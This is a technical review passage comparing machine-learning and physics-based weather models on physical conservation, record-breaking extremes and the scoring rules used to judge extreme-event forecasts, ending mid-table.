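The broadest test of conservation and balance, by Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, covered 366 ten-day forecasts from each model, one for every day of 2020. The table gives their results for the full ten days. Zero is best in every row, and the figures for water, energy and wind are relative to ERA5.

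| Measure | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dry air, % per day | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Change in water, % per day | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Change in energy, % per day | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Excess wind–pressure imbalance, m/s | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 |

GraphCast loses 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, which would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals. Pangu-Weather's loss of water is more serious, at nearly 3% in ten days. HRES, the physics-based model, also loses water, and its energy drifts more than GraphCast's. FuXi, another machine-learning model, did far worse on the measure of balance, with an excess of 29 metres per second by day ten.

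Pangu-Weather's wind has too much imbalance in Kasteleyn and colleagues' test and too little in Bonavita's. Kasteleyn and colleagues included latitudes down to 10 degrees, whereas Bonavita stopped at 20. At the lower latitudes, the Earth's rotation has so little effect that small errors in the height field imply large errors in the balanced wind. This probably explains some of the difference, and it shows how much a judgment about balance can depend on the choice of metric.

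Chen and colleagues also tested ensemble models on forecasts starting, again, on 26 June 2021, with 50 members each. After the first 12 hours, differences between the members of GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS grew about as fast as in the IFS ensemble at scales of 4,000 kilometres and above. Their maps also had realistic amounts of energy at every scale. But energy in the atmosphere passes, on balance, from small features to large ones. Over four and a half days, small-scale energy fell in the IFS ensemble but rose in GenCast and the AIFS, possibly because both add random noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. Some of the fall in the IFS ensemble may be noise fading from its perturbed starting maps, whereas the machine-learning models had no such perturbations. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* also reports that FourCastNet 3 gains total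 wind energy during a forecast, while most models trained on squared error lose it.

### Hybrid models and conservation constraints

NeuralGCM solves the equations of large-scale air motion, as a conventional model does, and uses a neural network for processes within each vertical column of air, such as clouds and radiation. Its developers wrote the solver so that they could train the network while the two interact, by comparing forecasts of up to five days with ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate that this training costs about six times as much as training GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

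In the table, NeuralGCM's totals of air and water were the steadiest, and its energy drifted less than that of every other model except GraphCast. But its air mass depends on surface pressures that the evaluators took from ERA5. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) reports that researchers keep the model stable in long simulations by fixing the global average surface pressure. Chen and colleagues found that small-scale energy falls in NeuralGCM's ensemble, as it does in the IFS ensemble. NeuralGCM's ensemble also has too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 kilometres, and Selz and Craig found no realistic butterfly effect in the model's deterministic version.

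An easier option is to leave the network as it is and add a penalty during training, for example for any change in the total mass of air. Kasteleyn and colleagues list several designs of this kind. Some target global totals, and others target fine detail or the relations between variables. A penalty on a global total can correct a drift like GraphCast's, but it can do little to improve the forecast of a local extreme, because it constrains only one number for the whole planet. A forecast could have exactly the right total and still put a city 6 degrees below its true temperature.

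There is also little evidence on how well hybrid models handle extremes. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), NeuralGCM reproduced the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave two, four and six days ahead but missed it ten days ahead. In a 40-year simulation, its hottest temperatures were slightly too low. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) notes that a NeuralGCM trained only on ERA5 inherits ERA5's weakness on extreme rain. The solver cannot correct this because the learned part of the model produces the rain.

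### Does a broken law predict failure in rare events?

Several models that fail these tests still forecast well. In Selz and Craig's first experiment, Pangu-Weather's three-day error in high-altitude wind was slightly smaller than ICON's. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's errors were similar to those of ECMWF's forecast for three days and slightly smaller after that, even when both started from ECMWF's analysis. GenCast has no realistic butterfly effect and gains small-scale energy, but in Price and colleagues' tests it predicted very rare temperatures and winds better than the IFS ensemble.

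The butterfly effect, the fast growth of tiny errors, may matter little for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it would dominate only if starting errors fell to 10–20% of their current size, though it may already limit forecasts in some situations. A model that doesn't reproduce the effect would give a badly misleading estimate of how much forecasts could improve with better observations.

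Other breaches of physical laws do affect extremes. Heavy rain needs strong rising motion, so a model whose vertical motion is 40% too weak will probably misrepresent the storms that produce it. In a forecast five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather made Typhoon Doksuri too weak, with a central pressure of 986 hectopascals, compared with 957 in ECMWF's forecast and 944 in the real storm. Smoothing could have caused both the weak storm and the weak vertical motion, so this case doesn't show that the physical inconsistency weakened the storm.

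Slow error growth can make a model underestimate the chance of extreme winds. After three days, ICON's wind variance was 1.9 times Pangu-Weather's, so its spread was about 1.4 times as wide. If the winds follow a bell curve, a wind with a 2.3% chance in ICON has only a 0.3% chance in Pangu-Weather, which is too low if ICON's spread is right. This calculation does not apply to ensemble models such as GenCast, which are trained to get the spread right.

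Hydrostatic balance doesn't guarantee that a forecast is realistic. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that the machine-learning models' forecasts were closer to hydrostatic balance than the ERA5 reanalysis was, and they attribute this to smoothing. A forecast that misses violent storms can easily pass a balance test.

### Do physics-based models extrapolate better?

The equations of motion are the same on a 50-degree day as on a 30-degree day, so a physics-based model can forecast a record temperature without earlier examples of one. A neural network learns only from its training examples. Selz and Craig describe it as interpolating and combining past weather developments, without direct information about physical laws.

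However, physics-based models use approximate formulas for convection, radiation, turbulence and exchanges with the ground, and these largely determine how hot a day becomes or how hard it rains in a forecast. Scientists tune the formulas to conditions they have observed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call them the leading source of structural uncertainty in physics-based models. In Selz and Craig's experiment, errors in the ICON model grew about a quarter as much at a grid spacing of 20 kilometres, where it approximated convection, as at 2.5 kilometres, where it simulated convection directly.

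NeuralGCM offers a partial test because it keeps the equations of motion and learns the rest. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers raised the model's sea surface temperatures. The model responded as expected to 1 and 2 degrees of warming but departed from physics-based expectations at 4 degrees. Those expectations came from other models, since nobody has observed a world with seas 4 degrees warmer. Still, the result suggests that keeping the equations of motion is not enough to ensure physically realistic behavior when the learned part has to work outside its training range.

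The formulas in a conventional model could also fail outside their range, but they usually have a physical form and a few tuned constants, while a network has millions of free parameters and no built-in limits. There is therefore reason to expect physics-based models to degrade more slowly in unfamiliar weather. If so, as events exceed the training record by wider margins, errors should grow much more in machine-learning models than in physics-based ones.

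## How did the models do on record-breaking heat, cold and wind?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on two years of weather. They collected the cases where heat, cold or wind over land broke the historical record, and compared forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with those from HRES. HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at almost every lead time. The machine-learning models forecast too few records, and the further an event went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it.

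### What counts as a record

Each record is for one grid cell and one calendar month. A cell's August heat record, for example, is the highest of about 4,800 ERA5 temperatures, one every six hours through the 39 Augusts from 1979 to 2017. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on the same years, so a value that breaks a record is also more extreme than any in their training data for that cell and month. Zhang and colleagues did not update the records after 2017, because a network does not learn from later events unless its developers retrain it.

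The test covered 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica at midnight and noon UTC each day in 2020. It included 162,751 heat records (about one in 1,100 cases), 53,345 wind records (about one in 3,400) and 32,991 cold records (about one in 5,400).

Not all of these records were dangerous, since a January day in Siberia can break the monthly heat record while staying below freezing. There were also far fewer separate events than records. A mid-latitude heatwave that sets records across 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres on five afternoons counts as about 9,000 records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this repeated counting, which probably makes their confidence bands too narrow.

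The main test used midnight and noon UTC, which fall in the morning or evening in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia, while heat records usually occur in the afternoon. This is probably why those regions had few or no records in the main test and more in a second test at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC. HRES also did better in the second test. GraphCast's 2020 forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included a few values beyond the 2017 records, which would have helped it.

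### Better on average, worse on records

Across all the weather of 2020, the results agreed with earlier benchmarks. GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three were better than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at record-breaking events, HRES did better. The gap was widest in the first days of the forecast and narrowed after day five. Blurring grows with lead time, so it is unlikely to fully explain this gap.

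The machine-learning models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, although each model's average bias over the whole year was small. The errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap at some local value.

Suppose the August record in some place is 40 degrees and a network never forecasts more than 40.5 there. Its forecast will be at least 0.5 degrees too low on a 41-degree day and at least 2.5 degrees too low on a 43-degree day. The real limit is less strict, because the models did forecast some records. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records, no matter how far the record was broken, and only slightly underestimated heat and wind records.

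The machine-learning models also forecast fewer records than ERA5 contained. HRES forecast about as many as the HRES analysis contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Because a model can forecast the right number of records in the wrong places, the team also measured precision, the share of forecast records that occur, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. If 100 records occur and a model forecasts 50, of which 40 are right, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

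They then shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual local variation. An upward shift detects more heat records but raises more false alarms, so a range of shifts gives a curve of precision against recall. HRES had the better curve for every kind of record and every lead time. A suitable shift could have corrected a model that was merely too cautious everywhere, so the machine-learning models must also have been worse at distinguishing record days from other days. In Lam and colleagues' test on the hottest 2% of temperatures, GraphCast had been better than HRES at distinguishing those extremes from other temperatures five and ten days ahead.

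The three machine-learning models also tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share their training data. A weather service that compared all three would therefore be less protected against missing a record than it might expect.

### How well the result holds up

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in many ways, and HRES stayed ahead in all of them at almost all lead times. The pattern was the same in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was moving towards its warm El Niño phase, and in 2020, when it was moving out of it. These shifts strongly influence where temperature records occur. The pattern also held across seasons and climate zones, and when they counted only the largest exceedance per month in each cell. A stricter definition, which compares each day with the 31 days around it in earlier years, left 90,471 heat and 18,054 cold records in 2020 and gave the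 same ranking. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one way of counting, but they reuse the same two years, so they add little independent evidence about extreme weather.

In the main test, the team followed the usual practice of scoring the machine-learning models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis. They also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all against the HRES analysis. HRES again did best, even though DeepMind had trained the operational GraphCast further on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

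That test also has a weakness, because the team still took the old records from ERA5. The HRES analysis exceeded the wind records 338,235 times in 2020, more than six times as often as ERA5 did, and the cold records 109,155 times, more than three times as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES's finer grid is responsible. If so, many of these "records" reflect differences between the two datasets, not unprecedented weather.

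Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred favours models that forecast extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, the team also selected cases by the forecasts, keeping those where operational GraphCast and HRES both predicted a record. HRES again had the smaller error, but on a much smaller set of cases.

### The case for an extrapolation failure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which they attribute to the lack of physical principles in the networks. They expect ensemble models to have similar difficulties because they also learn from ERA5. Team member Sebastian Engelke was more hopeful in an interview for Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). He said that models that produce several possible futures are more likely to capture records,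 and that researchers should test them.

The error grows with the margin by which a record is broken, which fits this account well. But a local record is only a rough test of extrapolation, because one network forecasts for every place on Earth. A temperature of 41 degrees may be new for a city in northern France but already appear in the network's training data for Spain. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and add that the atmosphere can be in a state unlike the training data without breaking any record.

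In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Engelke says that the laws of physics ensure that forecasts from models such as HRES stay reliable in conditions that have not been observed before. The test does not support a claim that strong, because HRES also mildly underestimated heat and wind records. The team also recommends that weather services run both kinds of model in parallel and not rely on machine learning alone for high-risk uses, which is easier to defend.

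### A milder definition of "extreme"

An earlier comparison was more favorable to machine learning. Olivetti and Messori (2024), *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES on 702 forecasts from 2020. The study pooled values from the whole globe and counted the most extreme 5% as extreme. GraphCast had a significantly lower RMSE than HRES on heat, cold and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather performed about as well as HRES overall, but was better on heat one to three days ahead and worse on heat and wind at longer lead times. With a 1% threshold, GraphCast no longer had an advantage on cold, but the results for heat and wind largely held.

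| | Zhang and colleagues | Olivetti and Messori |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "extreme" | Beyond the 1979–2017 record for the cell and month | Among the top or bottom 5% (or 1%) of values in the test year |
| Share of cases | About 0.1% for heat, less for cold and wind | 5% or 1% |
| Area | Land without Antarctica | Whole globe and separate regions |
| Grid spacing | 0.25 degrees | 1.5 degrees |
| Truth in the main test | ERA5 for machine-learning models, HRES analysis for HRES | ERA5 for all |

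The two definitions select very different weather. When values from the whole globe are pooled, an ordinary July afternoon of 40 degrees in the Sahara is extreme, while a January day of 15 degrees in Stockholm is not, even though it would be extremely unusual there. Olivetti and Messori's threshold also comes from the test year, so 5% of the values are extreme even in a quiet year, and none of them has to lie outside the range of the training data. They repeated the test with a separate threshold for each grid cell, which left 36 extreme cases per cell. Few differences between the models were then statistically significant.

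In agreement with the other paper, Olivetti and Messori found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather tended to underestimate the strongest heat and wind, especially at longer lead times. In North America, the models' five-day forecasts of the highest temperatures were about 2 degrees too low.

Machine-learning models may lead on moderate extremes and fall behind as events become rarer, but part of the disagreement between the papers may instead come from their different reference data. In an appendix, Olivetti and Messori scored HRES against its own analysis and the machine-learning models against ERA5, as Zhang and colleagues later did. With these references, HRES led on local extremes over land at short lead times, even with the 5% threshold.

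### Two objections to the extrapolation reading

Later papers object to the way Zhang and colleagues scored the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that when researchers keep only the cases where an extreme occurred, even a perfect forecast of the conditional mean is too low on average, and the error grows as they raise the threshold. Suppose the forecast is 39 degrees, the outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the record is 40. The outcomes above 40 average about 40.5, so the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average. It is 2.4 degrees too low for outcomes above 41 and 3.3 too low for those above 42. The error grows almost linearly with the threshold, although the forecast has no upper limit.

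Real results mix many places and forecast situations, so they may not follow this pattern exactly. An error that grows with the margin does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) rescored the same four models in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using a method that avoids selecting cases by outcome. They found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, even at record thresholds.

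The other objection is that the test compares different kinds of forecast, since GraphCast approximates the average of the possible outcomes and HRES follows only one. In the earlier cold front example, the mean forecast of 37.8 degrees never reaches the record of 40, while a random draw from the true distribution reaches it as often as the real temperature does. Averaging alone can therefore explain why GraphCast forecast too few records.

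It cannot explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. On the Fridays when the temperature reaches 42, the mean forecast is 4.2 degrees too low. The random draw is 6 degrees too low 70% of the time and exactly right otherwise, so its average error is also 4.2 degrees, but its RMSE is higher, at 5.0 degrees. If HRES were only a random draw from the same distribution, it would have had a higher RMSE than GraphCast on records.

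HRES may be better at detecting the conditions that lead to records, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or it may forecast extremes too often and benefit from how the cases were selected. The reference data may also have helped HRES. Zhang and colleagues note that where ERA5 shows a heat or cold record, the HRES analysis tends to be slightly less extreme, which gave HRES less extreme values to match. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against ERA5, the machine-learning models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records, but HRES was still more accurate on wind.

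## How should forecasts of extreme events be scored?

Zhang and colleagues' main test counted only cases where a record was broken, so it left out false alarms. This omission creates the forecaster's dilemma.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a city's record high is 40 degrees and three forecasters cover the same 100 summer days. On 90 days the weather is settled and the temperature reaches 34. On the other ten, a cold front may arrive late, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. Five of these days reach 42 and break the record, and the other five reach 36.

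The alarmist forecasts 42 every day. On the uncertain days, the averager forecasts 39, midway between 36 and 42, as a model trained on squared error would. The gambler picks one outcome for each uncertain day, as HRES in effect does, forecasting 42 on eight of the days and 36 on two. It correctly forecasts four records, raises four false alarms and misses one record. On settled days, the averager and the gambler both forecast 34.

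The table gives their results on six scores, all averages per day. Lower is better in every row.

| Score | Alarmist | Gambler | Averager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all days | 59.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Squared error, record days only | 0 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | 26.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
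| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If only the five record days count, the alarmist has no error, but over all 100 days its squared error is 33 times the gambler's. The gambler also beats the averager on the record days, although the averager's squared error over all 100 days is half the gambler's.

The score in the second row is the average of (x − y)² over the cases where y > t, with x the forecast, y the outcome and t the record. The best forecast under this score is the average of the outcomes beyond the record, however unlikely they are, so the score rewards forecasting a record every day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who exaggerates gets no penalty if the event doesn't occur, because nobody evaluates the forecast, and gets credit if it does.

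*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and demonstrated it on 10,000 simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and reported it honestly. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

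In a test with probability forecasts, they also varied how much the honest forecaster knew. When the outcome was highly predictable, the honest forecast scored better on the extreme cases too. Weather is more predictable one day ahead than ten, so selecting cases by outcome should distort comparisons least at short lead times. Zhang and colleagues found HRES's largest advantage at those lead times, so the dilemma probably doesn't explain all of it.

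Selecting cases by the forecasts also causes problems, because teams can adjust their forecasts to influence which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems on hours of heavy rain. If the agency counts the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 millimetres, one team can gain by forecasting 20 whenever it expects that to beat the rival's forecast, because doing so ensures the hour is counted. If the agency uses only the rival's forecasts to select hours, the rival can avoid the comparison by forecasting 19.9.

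Nobody tuned HRES to do well on this kind of test, but a score that rewards exaggeration also favours a model that happens to forecast extremes often. Zhang and colleagues' extra check, on cases where GraphCast and HRES both predicted a record, doesn't remove the problem, because it leaves out every record that either model missed and every false alarm that only one of them raised.

### Scores that count false alarms

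A better approach is to keep all 100 days and change what the score measures. For single-valued forecasts, Taggart splits the squared error into a part for values below a threshold and a part for values above it. The upper part is the threshold-weighted squared error,

s(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula looks awkward, but it reduces to four simple cases.

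| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Hit: forecast and outcome both beyond the record | (x − y)² |
| Miss: only the outcome beyond the record | (y − t)² |
| False alarm: only the forecast beyond the record | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither beyond the record | 0 |

Squared error can be split into one part for values above a threshold and another for values below it. With the threshold at the record of 40 degrees, a forecast of 39 on a day that reaches 41 scores 1 on the upper part, while a forecast of 41 on a day that reaches 39 scores 3. Both forecasts are wrong by 2 degrees, so the ordinary squared error is 4 in each case, and the lower part makes up the remainder. In their October 2026 paper, Biegert and colleagues prove that the upper part is always three times as large for the false alarm as for the miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides.

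Taggart interprets these scores as the average regret of many users, each of whom acts when the forecast passes a personal threshold, and this explains the ratio. For squared error, a user's regret after a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between that threshold and the actual temperature. In the false alarm, users with thresholds between 40 and 41 degrees act wrongly, and their thresholds are on average 1.5 degrees above the actual 39. In the miss, the same users wrongly fail to act, but their thresholds are on average only 0.5 degrees below the actual 41. The threefold penalty is therefore a by-product of keeping the mean as the best forecast, and does not measure the damage heatwaves cause.

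The score also doesn't distinguish between forecasts below the threshold. In the example, the averager gets 0.20, and so would someone who forecast 34 degrees every day and never identified the ten uncertain days. A model can get a respectable score without ever forecasting a record.

Probability forecasts allow better scores. The Brier score judges only whether the event occurs:

BS = (p − o)²,

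where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if not. A single-valued forecast amounts to a probability of 0 or 1. The averager misses all five records, while the gambler has one miss and four false alarms, so both are wrong on five days and score 0.05. An ensemble that puts half its members at 42 and half at 36 on each uncertain day scores 0.25 on those ten days, which averages to 0.025, half the error of the single-valued forecasts. The Brier score gives no weight to severity, so a day at 40.1 degrees counts the same as a day at 45.

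The threshold-weighted CRPS adds severity. It is the CRPS integral from the first section with the lower limit moved up to the record:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Researchers can get the same number by raising every forecast and outcome below 40 to exactly 40 and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, where the existing record is 40. If the temperature reaches 43, the score is about 1.4, because the forecast gave too little probability to such heat. If it reaches only 38, the score is about 0.6, because the forecast gave an 84% chance of a new record, which did not occur. Any other outcome up to 40 degrees gets the same score.

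Both are proper scores, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting their true probabilities. The threshold is fixed in advance and every day counts, so placing probability beyond the record on an ordinary day worsens the score. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with the threshold at the top 5%, the honest forecaster had a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better). However, a forecaster who gave the long-run distribution in every case scored 0.019. Exaggeration is easy to detect with this score, but it takes many cases to tell a skilled forecaster from an unskilled one in the tail.

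### Separating information from calibration

This still leaves open how to compare GraphCast with HRES, because both forecast single values and only GraphCast was trained to minimize a particular error measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster can choose the best single value only after learning which error measure will be used.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasters with identical information can rank differently depending on the error measure. In its simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one forecaster gave the mean of the possible outcomes, another the median, and a third the value with a 90% chance of not being exceeded. Each scored best on the error measure that suited their forecast, but not on the others. The 90% forecast had an RMSE of 12.5,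 compared with 7.6 for the mean.

The team's remedy is the potential CRPS, which turns each single-valued forecast into a probability forecast before scoring it. For one model, place and lead time, the method collects all the forecasts of the test period with their outcomes. It then assigns each forecast value the distribution of outcomes that gives the lowest average CRPS overall, with the constraint that a higher forecast can never receive a lower distribution. If a model's forecasts are always 3 degrees too low, the potential CRPS is unaffected, because the method fits the distributions to the observed outcomes.

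In the example, when the averager forecasts 39 degrees, the temperature is 42 half the time and 36 the other half. The gambler's eight forecasts of 42 are followed by four days at 42 and four at 36, and its two forecasts of 36 by one day at each temperature. After recalibration, both forecasters therefore give a 50% chance of a record on every uncertain day, and both score 0.05, the same as the ensemble. The gambler's choices between 42 and 36 added no information. The alarmist's constant forecast of 42 becomes a 5% chance every day, which is available from climate statistics alone.

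A related method, also in the October paper, splits an average score into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall average. Discrimination, or information content, is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. With ordinary squared error, the uncertainty in the example is 3.15, and discrimination is 2.25 for both the gambler and the averager. The averager has no miscalibration and scores 0.9. The gambler has a miscalibration of 0.9 and scores 1.8.

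Here "miscalibrated" means only that the forecast differs from the average outcome that follows it. Even a physically perfect model would be miscalibrated in this sense if it simulated just one possible course of the weather.

Gneiting and colleagues found that GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES, and that HRES's potential CRPS was very close to the actual CRPS of the IFS ensemble. That agreement suggests potential CRPS is a fair guide to what a weather service could achieve with the same model. In a June 2026 paper, Biegert and colleagues applied the threshold-weighted version to the weather of 2020. On monthly records for the whole globe, GraphCast did better than HRES at every lead time for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain.

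For records, though, the potential may be hard to realise. The method recalibrates with the outcomes of the test year, which a forecaster does not have. If a service recalibrates from past data, the resulting distributions contain only temperatures that have already occurred, so they give a new record zero probability. Every model then gets the same score, equal to the margin by which the record was broken. The June paper tried recalibrating from past data on milder extremes, using 2018–2019 to recalibrate Pangu-Weather and HRES and 2020 to test them. The ranking of the two models largely held for the hottest and coldest 1%, but the loss from not knowing the outcomes generally grew as the thresholds became more extreme.

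### How the choice of score changed the ranking for 2022

The October paper applied these scores side by side. One of its four authors is Zhongwei Zhang, who led the April 2026 study. The team compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora in 2022, a year outside the training data of all three. All four models started from the HRES analysis. The team scored their forecasts for one to ten days ahead against that analysis, using the same land area and definition of a record as the April study.

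With squared error on observed records only, HRES generally ranked first for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, as in the April study. With threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three machine-learning models at longer lead times. Aurora was generally best, and Pangu-Weather, usually last on observed records, often beat both HRES and GraphCast. With the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast were ahead on cold records at medium and long lead times.

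Counts of hits, misses and false alarms explain the reversal. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. GraphCast missed 70% and Aurora 73%, but only 50% of GraphCast's record forecasts and 29% of Aurora's were false alarms. The table converts the published rates into counts per 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
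|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES detects about twice as many of the records as Aurora but raises nine times as many false alarms. It therefore ranks above Aurora on a score that ignores false alarms and below it on one that penalizes them heavily. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error for heat, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's.

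The results for wind are different. HRES missed 62% of wind records, and 62% of its record forecasts were false alarms. GraphCast missed 91% of the records, and 68% of its record forecasts were false alarms. It raised fewer false alarms in total than HRES only because it rarely forecast a wind record.

When the team split the threshold-weighted squared error into its parts, discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the least informative. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, which rose steeply with lead time for HRES. This rise is expected of a model that predicts a single course of the weather, because that prediction is wrong more often at longer lead times.

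The heat result also depends on the region. Over land, HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. When the team added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES forecast only about a third as many as occurred, and Aurora beat it on heat even when only observed records counted. The team also acknowledges that using the HRES analysis as reference data probably favours HRES slightly.

### Which score suits which user

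A score is useful if it penalizes errors roughly in proportion to the harm they cause the person using the forecast. Suppose a town pays 1 unit each time it prepares for record heat, and preparing prevents all the damage. At the 2022 rates, a town acting on HRES would prepare 152 times for every 100 heat records and be unprepared for 47 of those records. The table gives the total cost for two levels of damage.

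| The town acts on | Damage of 3 units per unprepared record | Damage of 10 units per unprepared record |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 293 | 621 |
| GraphCast | 270 | 759 |
| Aurora | 258 | 770 |
| No forecast (never prepares) | 300 | 1,000 |

Relying on HRES costs least when the damage exceeds about 4.3 times the cost of preparing, and Aurora costs less than HRES below that ratio. Heatwaves that kill people surely exceed it, so the April study's conclusion in favor of HRES on heat holds for emergency planners who take a forecast at face value, even when false alarms are counted. The threshold-weighted squared error would mislead these planners because it penalizes false alarms more than misses.

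The town could do better with probabilities. If damage costs ten times as much as preparing, it should act whenever the chance of a record is above 10%. According to Taggart, the best single-valued forecast for such a user is a quantile, here the temperature with a 90% chance of not being exceeded. The matching score penalizes each miss by 0.9 and each false alarm by 0.1. For a weather service, whose users have different costs, the Brier score is a reasonable summary. It equals, up to a constant factor, the average regret of users whose ratios of cost to damage are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When severity also matters, as it does for hospitals planning staffing, the threshold-weighted CRPS is better.

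Threshold-weighted squared error suits users whose gains and losses rise in proportion to the temperature, such as a trader who buys electricity at a fixed price and earns more with each extra degree. Squared error on record days alone does not suit any decision, because nobody knows beforehand which days will set records. Developers can still use it to measure how far off their model is when a record occurs.

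The potential CRPS is for services that correct raw forecasts before publishing them and want to know which model to build on. A service that knows Aurora runs too cool could warn whenever its forecast comes within a degree of the record, which would catch more records but also raise more false alarms. If the models contain similar information, this should bring Aurora close to HRES. Zhang and colleagues' test with shifted forecasts suggests otherwise, because HRES still led. The forecaster's dilemma does not explain that lead, since precision counts false alarms.

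The two papers used different years, partly different models, and different methods of correcting the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues applied one rule everywhere, while the October paper recalibrated each grid cell separately, with the outcomes already known. The second method can remove a bias peculiar to one valley or coast, but a cell with one or two records in a year provides little data for the correction. A forecasting service would have to base the correction on past forecasts, and these results don't show how much of HRES's advantage on records would then remain.

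## Do ensemble models forecast records better, and does the choice of reference data matter?

Ensemble models give probabilities directly, so researchers can score them without the recalibration that GraphCast and HRES needed. Two preprints from October 2026 compared machine-learning ensembles with the IFS ensemble on the weather of 2022. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and GenCast on heat and found that both forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four models on heat, cold and wind. They found that machine learning also did better on temperature records, but much of its lead came from days when no record fell. In both papers, some rankings reversed when the reference data changed.

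### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues used daily forecasts, started at midnight UTC and running up to five days ahead, for 351,848 land cells on the 0.25-degree grid. WeatherNext 2 had 64 members, GenCast 56 (they call its operational version WeatherGen) and the IFS ensemble 50, and the scores correct for ensemble size. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis as the truth.

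A record in this test is a temperature above the ERA5 maximum of 1979–2017 for the same place, month and hour. Matching the hour lets an unusually warm night count as a record, but makes records easier to break because each threshold is the highest of about 1,200 past values, a quarter as many as in Zhang and colleagues' April study.

The table shows how much each forecast improved on the raw IFS ensemble three days ahead. The last row is the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

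| Forecast | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, hottest 10% | Brier score, records |
|---|---|---|---|
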